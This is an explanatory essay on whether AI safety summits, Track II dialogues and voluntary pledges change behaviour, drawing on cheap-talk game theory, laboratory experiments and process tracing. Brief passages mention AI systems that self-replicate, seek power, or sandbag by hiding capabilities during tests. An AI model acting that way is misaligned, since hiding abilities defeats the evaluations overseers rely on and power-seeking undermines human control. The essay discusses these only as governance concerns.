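# Do dialogues, summits and consensus statements count as AI safety progress?

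## What are these meetings and statements, and what is in dispute?

Since 2023, scientists, ministers and the heads of AI companies have met many times to discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could go wrong. Most of these meetings produced a text, such as a declaration, a pledge or a list of research priorities. The general word for this activity is convening, which covers both organising meetings on AI safety and the statements that come out of them. Many of the texts are consensus statements, meaning that the participants agreed on the wording and published it together. Almost none of the texts are legally binding. People disagree about whether this amounts to progress on safety, partly because they have different meetings in mind.

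Some of these meetings are private gatherings of scientists. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings Western and Chinese researchers together, held its third meeting, in Venice. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to the organisers' own release, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the scientists signed a consensus statement and took it straight to a group of policymakers.

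Government summits get far more attention. The first was the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to meet again. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, call the declaration the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

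Companies also make pledges at the summits. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen firms, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, agreed to a set of "voluntary commitments". AGORA, an archive of AI policy texts, reproduces them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The firms' main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Other companies joined later, and by February 2025 officials had added them to the UK government's page of the same title (2024).

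Researchers also meet to agree on what needs studying. One result is the Singapore consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that a second edition would follow within months, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a summary of the session. No laboratory or funder has to follow such a list, so it can work only by influencing what people choose to study.

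### Some vocabulary

Diplomats sort meetings by who is talking. In Track I, officials speak for their governments, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did in September 2026 when they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Track II brings together professors, former officials and think-tank staff, often with good connections in their capitals, who speak for themselves. They can take up subjects their governments "may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public", according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, which describes this as the attraction of such talks. American and Chinese experts have held a series of them and have worked through simulated crises together. The Venice dialogue belongs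 to Track II and Bletchley to Track I. Company pledges fit neither label well, since a firm that signs makes a promise about its own products.

Most of the resulting texts are soft law, meaning written rules or promises that states or companies accept without taking on a legal duty. Officials can still put considerable work into the wording. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that, before the Paris summit of February 2025, the European Commission brought drafts of the summit statement to a working party of EU member states three times in January, collected their comments and revised the text. The same document classes the statement as a "non-binding instrument". A sceptic will see this as wasted effort, while a defender will reply that governments would not spend weeks commenting on wording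 that didn't matter.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley defined it by comparison with "today's most advanced models", and the companies in Seoul used nearly the same wording. Because the most advanced models keep changing, a pledge about frontier models covers different products every year.

A red line is an AI capability or action that its proponents think should never be allowed. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to give them "robust enforcement mechanisms", as reported in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. They didn't specify which red lines they wanted. Many of them had signed an earlier, more specific statement calling for a ban on AI systems that replicate or carry out cyberattacks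 on their own, seek power, or hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging).

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The government summits form a series, though the hosts have renamed it each time and the signers keep changing. China joined the Bletchley text but appears on neither list of signers in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign. ThePrint counted 58 countries among the Paris signers, plus the EU and the African Union, and the list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) also includes a French university and the AI company Hugging Face.

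The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Sources differ on the total number of endorsers. Fortune reported 88 countries and organisations, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian public information portal Vikaspedia, gives a total of 91.

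In 2026 there were more meetings, spread across more forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a G7 summit that included a lunch with AI executives, a first UN dialogue with every member state and a large Chinese conference, all between mid-June and late July. Not all the meetings concerned safety. At a supply-chain summit in June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

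In the autumn, six American firms signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, mentioned in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an Azerbaijani agency's version of a Reuters story. In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would amount to a red line, though this is Bessent's account. It also concerns military AI, which the summit series avoids. The Paris signers limited their statement to civil uses of AI and noted that earlier summits had done the same.

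Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027 (digitalswitzerland, *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, 2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the government's plans. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

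| Date | Meeting | Who signed or agreed | Does it bind anyone? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | No | UK government |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither | No | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
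| 21 May 2024 | Company pledges, Seoul | 16 companies at first | No, voluntary | AGORA |
| 10–11 Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; not the US or the UK | No | ThePrint |
| 18–19 Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US and China | No, "voluntary and non-binding" | Embassy of India, Belgrade |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian | G7 leaders: nine declarations, one on children's safety online | No, political declarations | Tanner and colleagues |
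| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | All 193 member states took part | A forum for talks | Tanner and colleagues |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | 29 countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear what members must do | Tanner and colleagues |
| Sept 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Washington | US and China: an alert system for AI incidents | Political understanding | The Straits Times |
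| Sept 2026 | White House accord | Six US companies | No formal enforcement | Report |
| Nov 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | US and China: humans involved in military decisions that use AI, on Bessent's account | Political understanding | The Straits Times |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Planned | – | digitalswitzerland |

### What the two sides hold

Sceptics argue that a government can sign a text that requires nothing of it whether or not it cares about the subject, so its signature is little evidence of what it will do next. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk", although the meetings themselves do cost money. The Swiss Federal Council expects to spend about six million francs on the main event in Geneva. In New Delhi, Russia and Ukraine endorsed the same declaration, and so did Iran and Israel. This is weak evidence by itself, because enemies sometimes accept the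 same binding treaty, but the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, so it can't have been hard to endorse.

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, made a version of the argument to the New Delhi panel, warning that without an agency to enforce them, standards "remain strong on paper but have no impact". The wording comes from Digital Watch's summary and may not be exactly his. He was also talking about rules in South-East Asia, where he wants stronger institutions, and he does not oppose meetings. Transformer made a similar complaint about the red-lines appeal, judging it "unlikely to move the needle on concrete governance", mainly because the American government opposed that sort of agreement. Participants in a July 2026 discussion described the new Shanghai organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, according to a summary by Tanner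 and colleagues that does not name the speakers.

Defenders mostly accept that the texts bind nobody, but they think regular meetings help people trust each other, settle which problems deserve attention, and do the groundwork for agreements that may come years later. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, gave this view shortly before the New Delhi summit. He expected no treaties from it, but said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that coordination between countries can be informal and that summits "really help that kind of coordination to happen". The British government made a similar argument about Seoul, where ministers said they would work out at what point a model's risks become severe. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the government called this "an important first step" towards global standards. The ministers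 hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. Sceptics would see this as the usual outcome, while defenders would say the work is still at an early stage.

The two camps are closer than they can seem. According to Report, Bengio was among about 400 scientists who, in October 2026, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks and argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. He can believe this and still value meetings, because a meeting may help and still fall well short of what the problem requires. Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a declaration can replace a law. The dispute is over whether talk without enforcement has any effect and, if so, how much and through whom.

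### Three meanings of progress

The answer depends on what "progress" means, and people use the word in three ways. It can mean only that an event took place, such as sixteen companies signing a text in Seoul. It can mean that someone acted differently because of the meeting, such as a company writing a safety framework it would not otherwise have written. Or it can mean that a catastrophe became less likely or less severe.

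Companies can sign a pledge without keeping it. After the deadline for the Seoul pledges had passed, a civil-society tracker that ITU cites found that six of the sixteen firms that signed had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Even full compliance may have nothing to do with the summit. The UK government expected leading developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", and a company that had one before Seoul cannot have written it because of the summit.

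The effect on risk is even harder to measure. In February 2026, after more than two years of summits, Bengio told Transformer that AI capabilities were advancing much faster than anyone's ability to manage the dangers. The summits may still have helped, since the gap might have grown wider without them. But nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and estimates of the overall risk are far too rough to show the effect of one meeting.

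The main test of a meeting or statement is therefore whether it changed what people did. Such changes leave records of who acted and when, such as a published policy, a new budget line or a clause in a law. A meeting that left everyone acting exactly as before cannot have made AI safer. Passing the test is less conclusive evidence about safety, because a company can publish a framework and carry on much as before.

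The test still needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the meeting. The UK government told Parliament in a statement about Bletchley that it had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies and had launched an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Both count as changes in behaviour. But a government worried enough about AI to host a summit might well have founded the institute without holding one.

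## When can talk without enforcement change behaviour?

Economists have studied cheap talk since the early 1980s, mostly without diplomacy in mind. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". They think a speaker can still have a reason to tell the truth, because the listener acts on the message and the speaker has to live with what the listener does. If misleading the listener would hurt the speaker too, the speaker does better by being honest. They think the usual complaint, that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when lying carries no direct penalty, mistakenly overlooks this.

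They illustrate this with a job applicant named Sally and an employer with two posts to fill, one demanding and one easy. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong post, she describes her ability truthfully and the employer believes her. If the demanding post pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Nobody would punish her for lying in either case, but only in the first do she and the employer want the same thing.

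But common interests don't guarantee that talk will work. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, which leaves the listener no reason to pay attention. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It is less absurd for a summit communiqué that officials draft expecting nobody to act on it.

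### Scientists advising governments

Most advice falls between Sally's two cases, because the adviser and the listener agree on some things and not others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. An adviser knows something that the listener doesn't and sends a message about it, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose the danger of the next generation of AI is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A government sets the strictness of its rules on the same scale and wants it to match the danger. The scientists who advise the government want rules that are stricter by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

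Let *b* be 0.1. Exact reports can't work, because if the government believed them, scientists who knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the scientists would start adding 0.2, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A cruder report can survive. Let the scientists say only "modest" or "serious", with the line between the two at some point *t*. A government that hears "modest" sets its policy in the middle of the lower range, at *t*/2, and one that hears "serious" chooses (1 + *t*)/2. Scientists who find the danger exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two words, or others close to the line would misreport. Their preferred policy, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two policies on offer:

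*t* + *b* = ½ [ *t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2 ], which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

This is the two-message case of a condition that Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), give for any number of messages. The line is above zero only if *b* is below 1/4. Scientists with a larger bias would say "serious" at every level of danger, and the government would ignore them.

When *b* is 0.1, the line between "modest" and "serious" falls at 0.3, and the government responds to the two words with policies of 0.15 and 0.65. Scientists who find a danger of 0.25 would like a policy of 0.35. Saying "modest" gets them 0.15, which is 0.20 too low, while saying "serious" gets them 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. They therefore tell the truth, even though they want stricter rules than the government does, because exaggerating would move policy further from what they want. Without advice, the government would choose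 0.5 and its average squared error would be 0.083. With the two words, the error falls to 0.031. A third word would be credible only if *b* were below 1/12.

Vague wording therefore doesn't by itself mean a consensus statement has failed, since governments might not believe anything more exact. The model also implies that a warning from cautious people is less informative than a reassurance from them. "Serious" covers 70% of the scale, so it moves policy only from 0.5 to 0.65, while "modest" covers the other 30% and moves policy from 0.5 to 0.15.

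The model assumes that everyone knows *b*. Real governments have to guess how far a group of scientists leans towards caution, and much of the quarrel over AI warnings is about this. The model also reduces the subject to one number. When there are several risks, people may believe an adviser's ranking of them even if they would not believe his claims about their size. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes this result, which is due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants the customer to buy something. If the seller just says which of the two is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the customer also benefits. This counts in favour of ranked research priorities over general alarm. Aybas and Callander (2024) show that in complex settings a biased expert need not give up influence to be credible, though it is an open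 question whether AI policy is complex in the way their model requires.

A second adviser can also help. In Wolitzky's account, if two advisers with different biases report separately, the listener can get the whole truth by threatening to choose a policy both dislike whenever their reports conflict, as long as the biases are small relative to the range of possible policies. When Chinese and Western scientists negotiate a consensus statement, they settle the wording together, so their governments lose this cross-check. The governments learn only that people with different interests were willing to sign the same text, though that still has some value.

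*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a related result by Krishna and Morgan, in which a preliminary meeting improves the advice that follows. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the two sides use the meeting to exchange random messages that determine whether the adviser will reveal more later. The adviser dislikes that risk and so reveals more at the start. Trust plays no part in this, so the result doesn't support the usual argument for a dialogue series, which is that repeated meetings build trust.

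### Promises between rivals

Unlike advice, which is about facts, a declaration or pledge is mostly about what the signers will do. Whether it changes their behaviour depends on what each side gains by breaking its word. Two games show how much it depends on this. In each, two rivals choose between restraint and racing. The numbers are payoffs, where higher is better, and only their order and relative size matter.

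| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 7 each | 9 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 8 for the racer, 5 for the other | 8 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 6 each | 7 each |

The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma come from Farrell and Rabin, who present it as a story about effort in a joint project. A side that races gets 8 rather than 7 if its rival holds back, and 6 rather than 5 if its rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 6 each, when they could have had 7 each by holding back. Promises should not change this outcome. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to keep it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma is neither.

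The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, differs in that each side prefers restraint if the other restrains. It then earns 9 by restraining and 8 by racing. If the other side races, racing earns 7 and restraint earns 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the rivals can end up stuck in the worse one out of fear. The game theorist Robert Aumann published these payoffs in 1990. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint then earns 9*p* on average, and racing earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Restraint earns more only if *p* is above 7/8, so a government that is 80% sure its rival will restrain still does better on average by racing.

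A promise of restraint is self-committing here, because a side that expects to be believed also expects its rival to restrain, and then wants to restrain too. But Aumann objected that the promise doesn't supply the missing confidence, since a side that intends to race would make it as well. A racer gets 8 against a restrained rival and only 7 against another racer. Aumann therefore concluded that an agreement to restrain "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

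Farrell and Rabin conceded that this argument had force but suspected, without offering proof, that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the players together. According to Charness, Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a player chooses a move before speaking, since a player who has already decided to race has every reason to lie, but the outcome is much less clear if the player speaks before choosing.

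### What happened in the laboratory

Charness tested the disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students. They played ten rounds with randomly drawn, anonymous partners and earned about ten dollars on average. In most versions, one player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show their intended move, and the partner read it before choosing.

| Version | Senders who promised restraint | Pairs in which both restrained |
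|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no messages | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, promise before the sender's choice | 95% | 86% |
| Assurance game, promise after the sender's choice | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before the sender's choice | 79% | 2% |

Aumann's logic failed in the version where the promise came first. Charness tested that version with three sets of payoffs, one of them Aumann's own multiplied by ten, and both players showed restraint in 77 of 90 pairs. Senders kept 79 of their 89 promises (89%), just above the 87.5% at which trusting a promise becomes worthwhile. The theory held up very well in the prisoner's dilemma, where only seven of the 71 senders who promised to cooperate did so.

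Charness's results also supported Farrell's point about order. When senders had already chosen before sending their messages, some groups of players still settled on restraint while others gradually turned to racing, and on Charness's most cautious statistical test the results were indistinguishable from those without messages. A company that has bought its chips and fixed its release date before it signs a pledge is in much the same position. A meeting is more likely to change behaviour if it takes place while plans are still open.

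Earlier experiments were less encouraging about two-way promises, which is what summits produce. Charness describes one by Cooper and colleagues (1992) in which mutual restraint rose from 0% without messages to 53% when one player could send them and 90% when both could. But in that game, a player who raced earned the same whatever the rival did, and so had no motive to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested a game in which players did have that motive. With two-way messages, players promised restraint 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% when they couldn't communicate. When both players had promised restraint, only half of their choices kept the promise, compared with 96% when the same team reran the Cooper game.

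Charness then tried the Clark payoffs with one-way written messages, and both players showed restraint in 84% of pairs. He couldn't tell whether the gap came from the direction of the messages, the use of paper instead of computers, or the participants. The experiments show that talk raises restraint in an assurance game, but the size of the effect varies a lot between set-ups. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the students played for pocket money, knew every payoff exactly and learned what their partner had done after each round, and two states competing over AI can't count on any of these conditions.

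### How talk stops being cheap

Outside the laboratory, people can make a promise more believable, most simply by making it public. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that organisers consider publishing a summary after a meeting, because it can create common knowledge that experts in both the United States and China are worried. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Guest and colleagues want to remove the fear that leads each country to skip safety measures because it expects the other to skip them, which is the bad outcome of an assurance game. Private worry doesn't help with this, however widespread it is. A public statement might, but the belief that has to exceed seven-eighths is about what the rival government will do, and a statement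 by scientists affects that belief only indirectly.

Reputation can make rivals keep an agreement if they expect to meet again. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each holds back until the other cheats, after which both race in every round. A cheat gets 8 once and 6 from then on, while an honest player gets 7 every time. A side therefore gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two firms that agree to cut their output. They point out that a firm that meant to cheat would still want its rival to accept the deal, so Aumann's objection applies here too. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support the law. Regulators would have little reason to worry about such talk if it never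 helped firms collude. But a side that expects to win the AI race outright may not expect another round, so reputation may not restrain it.

Breaking a public promise can also hurt a leader at home. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that citizens punish leaders who take a public stand in a crisis and then back down. These "audience costs" make a public threat more credible than a private one, and Fearon expected them to be higher in democracies. He was writing about military crises, which voters follow closely, whereas few voters could name a promise from the Bletchley summit. An AI pledge creates audience costs only if somebody notices when the leader breaks it and cares enough to cause political trouble.

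Deadlines and precise wording make breaches easier to notice. The Seoul pledges were due at the Paris summit, so a tracker could later count the companies that had not met them. No such count was possible for the Bletchley promise to meet again and keep talking.

Monitoring changes more, because a claim that outsiders can check is no longer cheap talk. Sobel explains that when speakers can prove their claims and cannot lie, the best performer proves how good it is, the next best does the same so that nobody takes it for something worse, and this continues down the line until silence looks like an admission. If AI companies could prove how safe their models were, competition might force most of them to disclose without any law. But some claims are hard to prove. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays well by playing, but she can't prove that she plays no better than that, since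 she may be holding back. The same goes for dangerous capabilities. A company can demonstrate that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, while a failed test may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model was sandbagging. Many promises fall between cheap talk and provable claims, and Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this range as a continuum. Even a small deterrent, such as the embarrassment a lie would cause a chief executive, can matter.

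A speaker can also send a costly signal, an act that wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who didn't mean it. Sobel takes the classic example, education, from Michael Spence. Employers can infer ability from a degree if earning one is easier for able students and not worth the trouble for weaker ones. Spending money is therefore not enough. Six million Swiss francs for a summit is a trivial sum to a state, and one that had no intention of restraining its AI companies could afford it just as easily. Delaying a profitable model would be a stronger signal, because such a state would be less willing to do it. Costly signals are also wasteful, since in Sobel's standard model every sender except the weakest gives up more than would be necessary if the truth were known. Two governments that could check on each other directly would not need them.

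### Easy promises are easy to keep

Even when signers keep their word, the agreement may not have changed their behaviour. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states comply with most treaties most of the time and concluded that enforcement matters little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need more enforcement. High compliance without enforcement may therefore show only that the agreements were shallow.

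A pledge with a low compliance rate can change more behaviour than one that every signer keeps. If sixteen companies pledge to publish a safety policy and all of them do, but fifteen had already planned to, the pledge changed what one company did. If only four of the sixteen keep a pledge to delay any model that fails a safety test, but none of the four would otherwise have delayed anything, that pledge changed what four companies did. Judging a pledge's effect therefore requires evidence of what the signers would have done otherwise, such as dated plans and drafts from before the meeting.

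Defenders of dialogues and summits can answer that a shallow agreement may be a step towards a deeper one. Downs and his co-authors did not rule this out. But anyone who makes this argument should be able to point to the later agreement, or at least to demands that got tougher from one meeting to the next.

### Which game are the AI powers playing?

Whether talk changes behaviour without enforcement depends on what governments are promising. Setting up an alert system for serious AI incidents between two governments is close to a pure coordination problem, like that of two friends who want to eat together and only need to agree where. Both governments would rather hear about a runaway system than not, so talk should work well, at least when an alert wouldn't reveal a secret.

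Company pledges are a harder case. Publishing a document is easy, and anyone can check that a firm has done it, but a promise to hold back a lucrative model looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, especially for a firm that fears losing its customers permanently. Bengio distrusts voluntary company commitments but has faith in summits between countries. Both views would make sense if rival companies were in a prisoner's dilemma and rival states only lacked assurance that the others would cooperate.

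People disagree most about a race between the United States and China for the most powerful systems. Guest and colleagues describe a problem of assurance, in which each side might hold back if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman read the race the same way in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that it would be too dangerous even for the winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the leader to gain a decisive military advantage and thought hopes of a safety treaty fanciful. If he is right about what the winner gets, promises of restraint would change behaviour about as little as they did among the students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

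Much of this disagreement is about how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma above, that if anyone races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both sides with 0. Racing alone against a restrained rival is then worth 8(1 − *q*) on average, compared with 7 for mutual restraint. Once *q* is above 1/8, each side does better by holding back if the other does, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. At a *q* of 0.2, restraint is the better choice for a side that is only about 57% sure the other will hold back. So a dialogue that persuaded both governments of a risk that high could change their behaviour more than any promise they exchanged. But the scientists trying to persuade them would be known to favour caution, so governments would discount what they said.

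## What evidence would show that a meeting changed what someone did?

Suppose a summit asks AI companies to publish safety policies, and six months later a company publishes one. The hosts will probably take the credit. To check whether they deserve it, someone has to find out how much the company did and whether the summit was the reason.

How much an actor did is the easier part, and a scale of four steps is enough to describe it.

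| Step | What happened | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People met or signed a text | Attendance list, published statement |
| 2 | An actor wrote the words into its own rules | Company policy, ministry guidance, technical standard |
| 3 | An actor committed money, staff or legal power | Budget line, job posts, law with penalties |
| 4 | An actor did something costly that it would otherwise have avoided | Delayed release of a model, acceptance of outside inspectors |

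The Bletchley Declaration alone is at step 1, and would still be there if every country had signed it. A company that copies a pledge into its safety framework is at step 2, and a government that pays for a testing institute is at step 3. Step 4 requires giving up something one wanted to do, so a company that delays a model because it isn't finished doesn't qualify, even though it loses revenue. The steps can happen out of order, since a government can fund an institute without copying a line from any declaration.

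Only step 4 accounts for what the actor would have done without the meeting. Companies and governments can reach steps 2 and 3 for reasons unrelated to it.

### Why the cause is hard to see

Comparing those who signed with those who didn't can mislead, because signers tend to choose texts that ask for little they hadn't already planned, as Downs and his co-authors argued about treaties. In an invented example, twelve of twenty companies sign a pledge to publish a safety policy. A year later, ten of the twelve signers have one (83%), compared with two of the eight non-signers (25%). But suppose eight of the signers and one of the non-signers already had a policy before the summit. Of the companies that didn't, two of the four signers wrote one (50%), compared with one of the seven non-signers (14%). The gap shrinks from 58 percentage points to 36, and it now reflects only three new policies.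 Even these groups may not be comparable, since a company that was about to write a policy had more reason to sign.

Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't can also understate a summit's effect. If big companies sign and customers start to expect a safety policy from everyone, companies that never signed may publish policies too.

A meeting and a later decision can also have the same cause. Guest and colleagues attribute the demand for AI safety dialogues to alarm after events such as the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that alarm could have moved governments to act without any meeting. Unofficial diplomacy has the same problem. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace, cites David Capie's study of South-East Asian dialogues. Capie argues that officials are most likely to take up ideas from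 such meetings in times of change, when they are looking for new ones. If he is right, dialogues will look most influential when officials were about to change course anyway.

Henry Kissinger's opening to China may be an example of meetings changing policy. Founders Pledge, which has supported US–China dialogues, retells the historian Niall Ferguson's account of it in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. In the 1960s Kissinger attended several of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Through these contacts he went to Prague, where in 1967 a Czech with ties to intelligence told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later he became national security adviser and went on to pursue one. Although the contact, the idea and the decision came in the right order, Founders Pledge isn't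 confident that Pugwash deserves the credit, because Kissinger already knew how European states had balanced against each other, and any adviser might have seen the opportunity once China and the Soviet Union were fighting on their border.

Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, funded and helped run fourteen meetings between influential Americans and Iranians from 2002 to 2008. One of its own advisers reviewed them in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)* (Slim, 2010). Slim concedes that it is hard to link an idea from a dialogue to a particular decision, so she judges the meetings against their stated objectives, which included opening a channel, building trust within the group and passing insights to decision-makers. The group could have achieved all of these without either government doing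 anything differently. Slim also counts it as an achievement that the dialogue began and lasted six years. She is frank about the limits of the talks, including Iran's decision in 2007 to suspend all such contacts, but most of what she counts as success is at step 1.

Closed meetings leave outsiders little to check. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule for AI safety dialogues, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They think people will speak more freely under the rule, though they admit that confidentiality can harm accountability. Full minutes of the formal sessions might not help much either, because Chinese participants often read out prepared statements there and are more candid in side conversations, according to Founders Pledge.

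### Tracing the steps in between

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by checking each step between the supposed cause and the result. If a summit pledge made a company write a safety policy, someone at the company must have known about the pledge, someone must have asked for a policy that would satisfy it, and the drafters must have started work after that. An investigator looks for traces of each step and asks how likely those traces would be if the claim were false.

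An invented example shows the arithmetic. Before looking at any evidence, an investigator puts the odds that a summit caused a company's policy at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. She then learns that the company published the policy in the last week before the summit's deadline. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this timing if the summit was the cause and a 20% chance if it wasn't, so the timing is four times likelier if the summit was the cause. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds by four:

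1/3 × 4 = 4/3.

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Had the company published at some other time, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 12, or 8%. A more sceptical colleague who started from odds of 1 to 9 would accept the same evidence and reach only 31%. Neither of them could multiply by four again after finding a press release that mentions the deadline, because the release is nearly the same evidence.

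The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Andrew Bennett later connected these to this kind of reasoning about probability. The table applies the four kinds to the same company, again starting from 25%. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the summit was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
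|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chief executive praised the summit | 50% | 40% | 29% | 22% |
| Hoop | Drafting began after the company heard of the pledge | 99% | 60% | 35% | under 1% |
| Smoking gun | An internal email asks for a policy because the company signed | 20% | 0.5% | 93% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete board minutes give the pledge as the reason | 95% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

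A claim that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but many false claims pass. Smoking-gun evidence, such as an email crediting the meeting for a decision, nearly settles the matter. Its absence means little, because people seldom write down why they want something. Outsiders can usually find publication dates but almost never see a company's emails or board minutes, so they will be better at ruling claims out than at proving them.

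A summit may also have changed a policy without causing it, for example by bringing it forward six months or adding one clause. An investigator should then test the claim about the date or the clause. The existence of a draft from before the summit doesn't disprove that claim.

### Dates, copied words and witnesses

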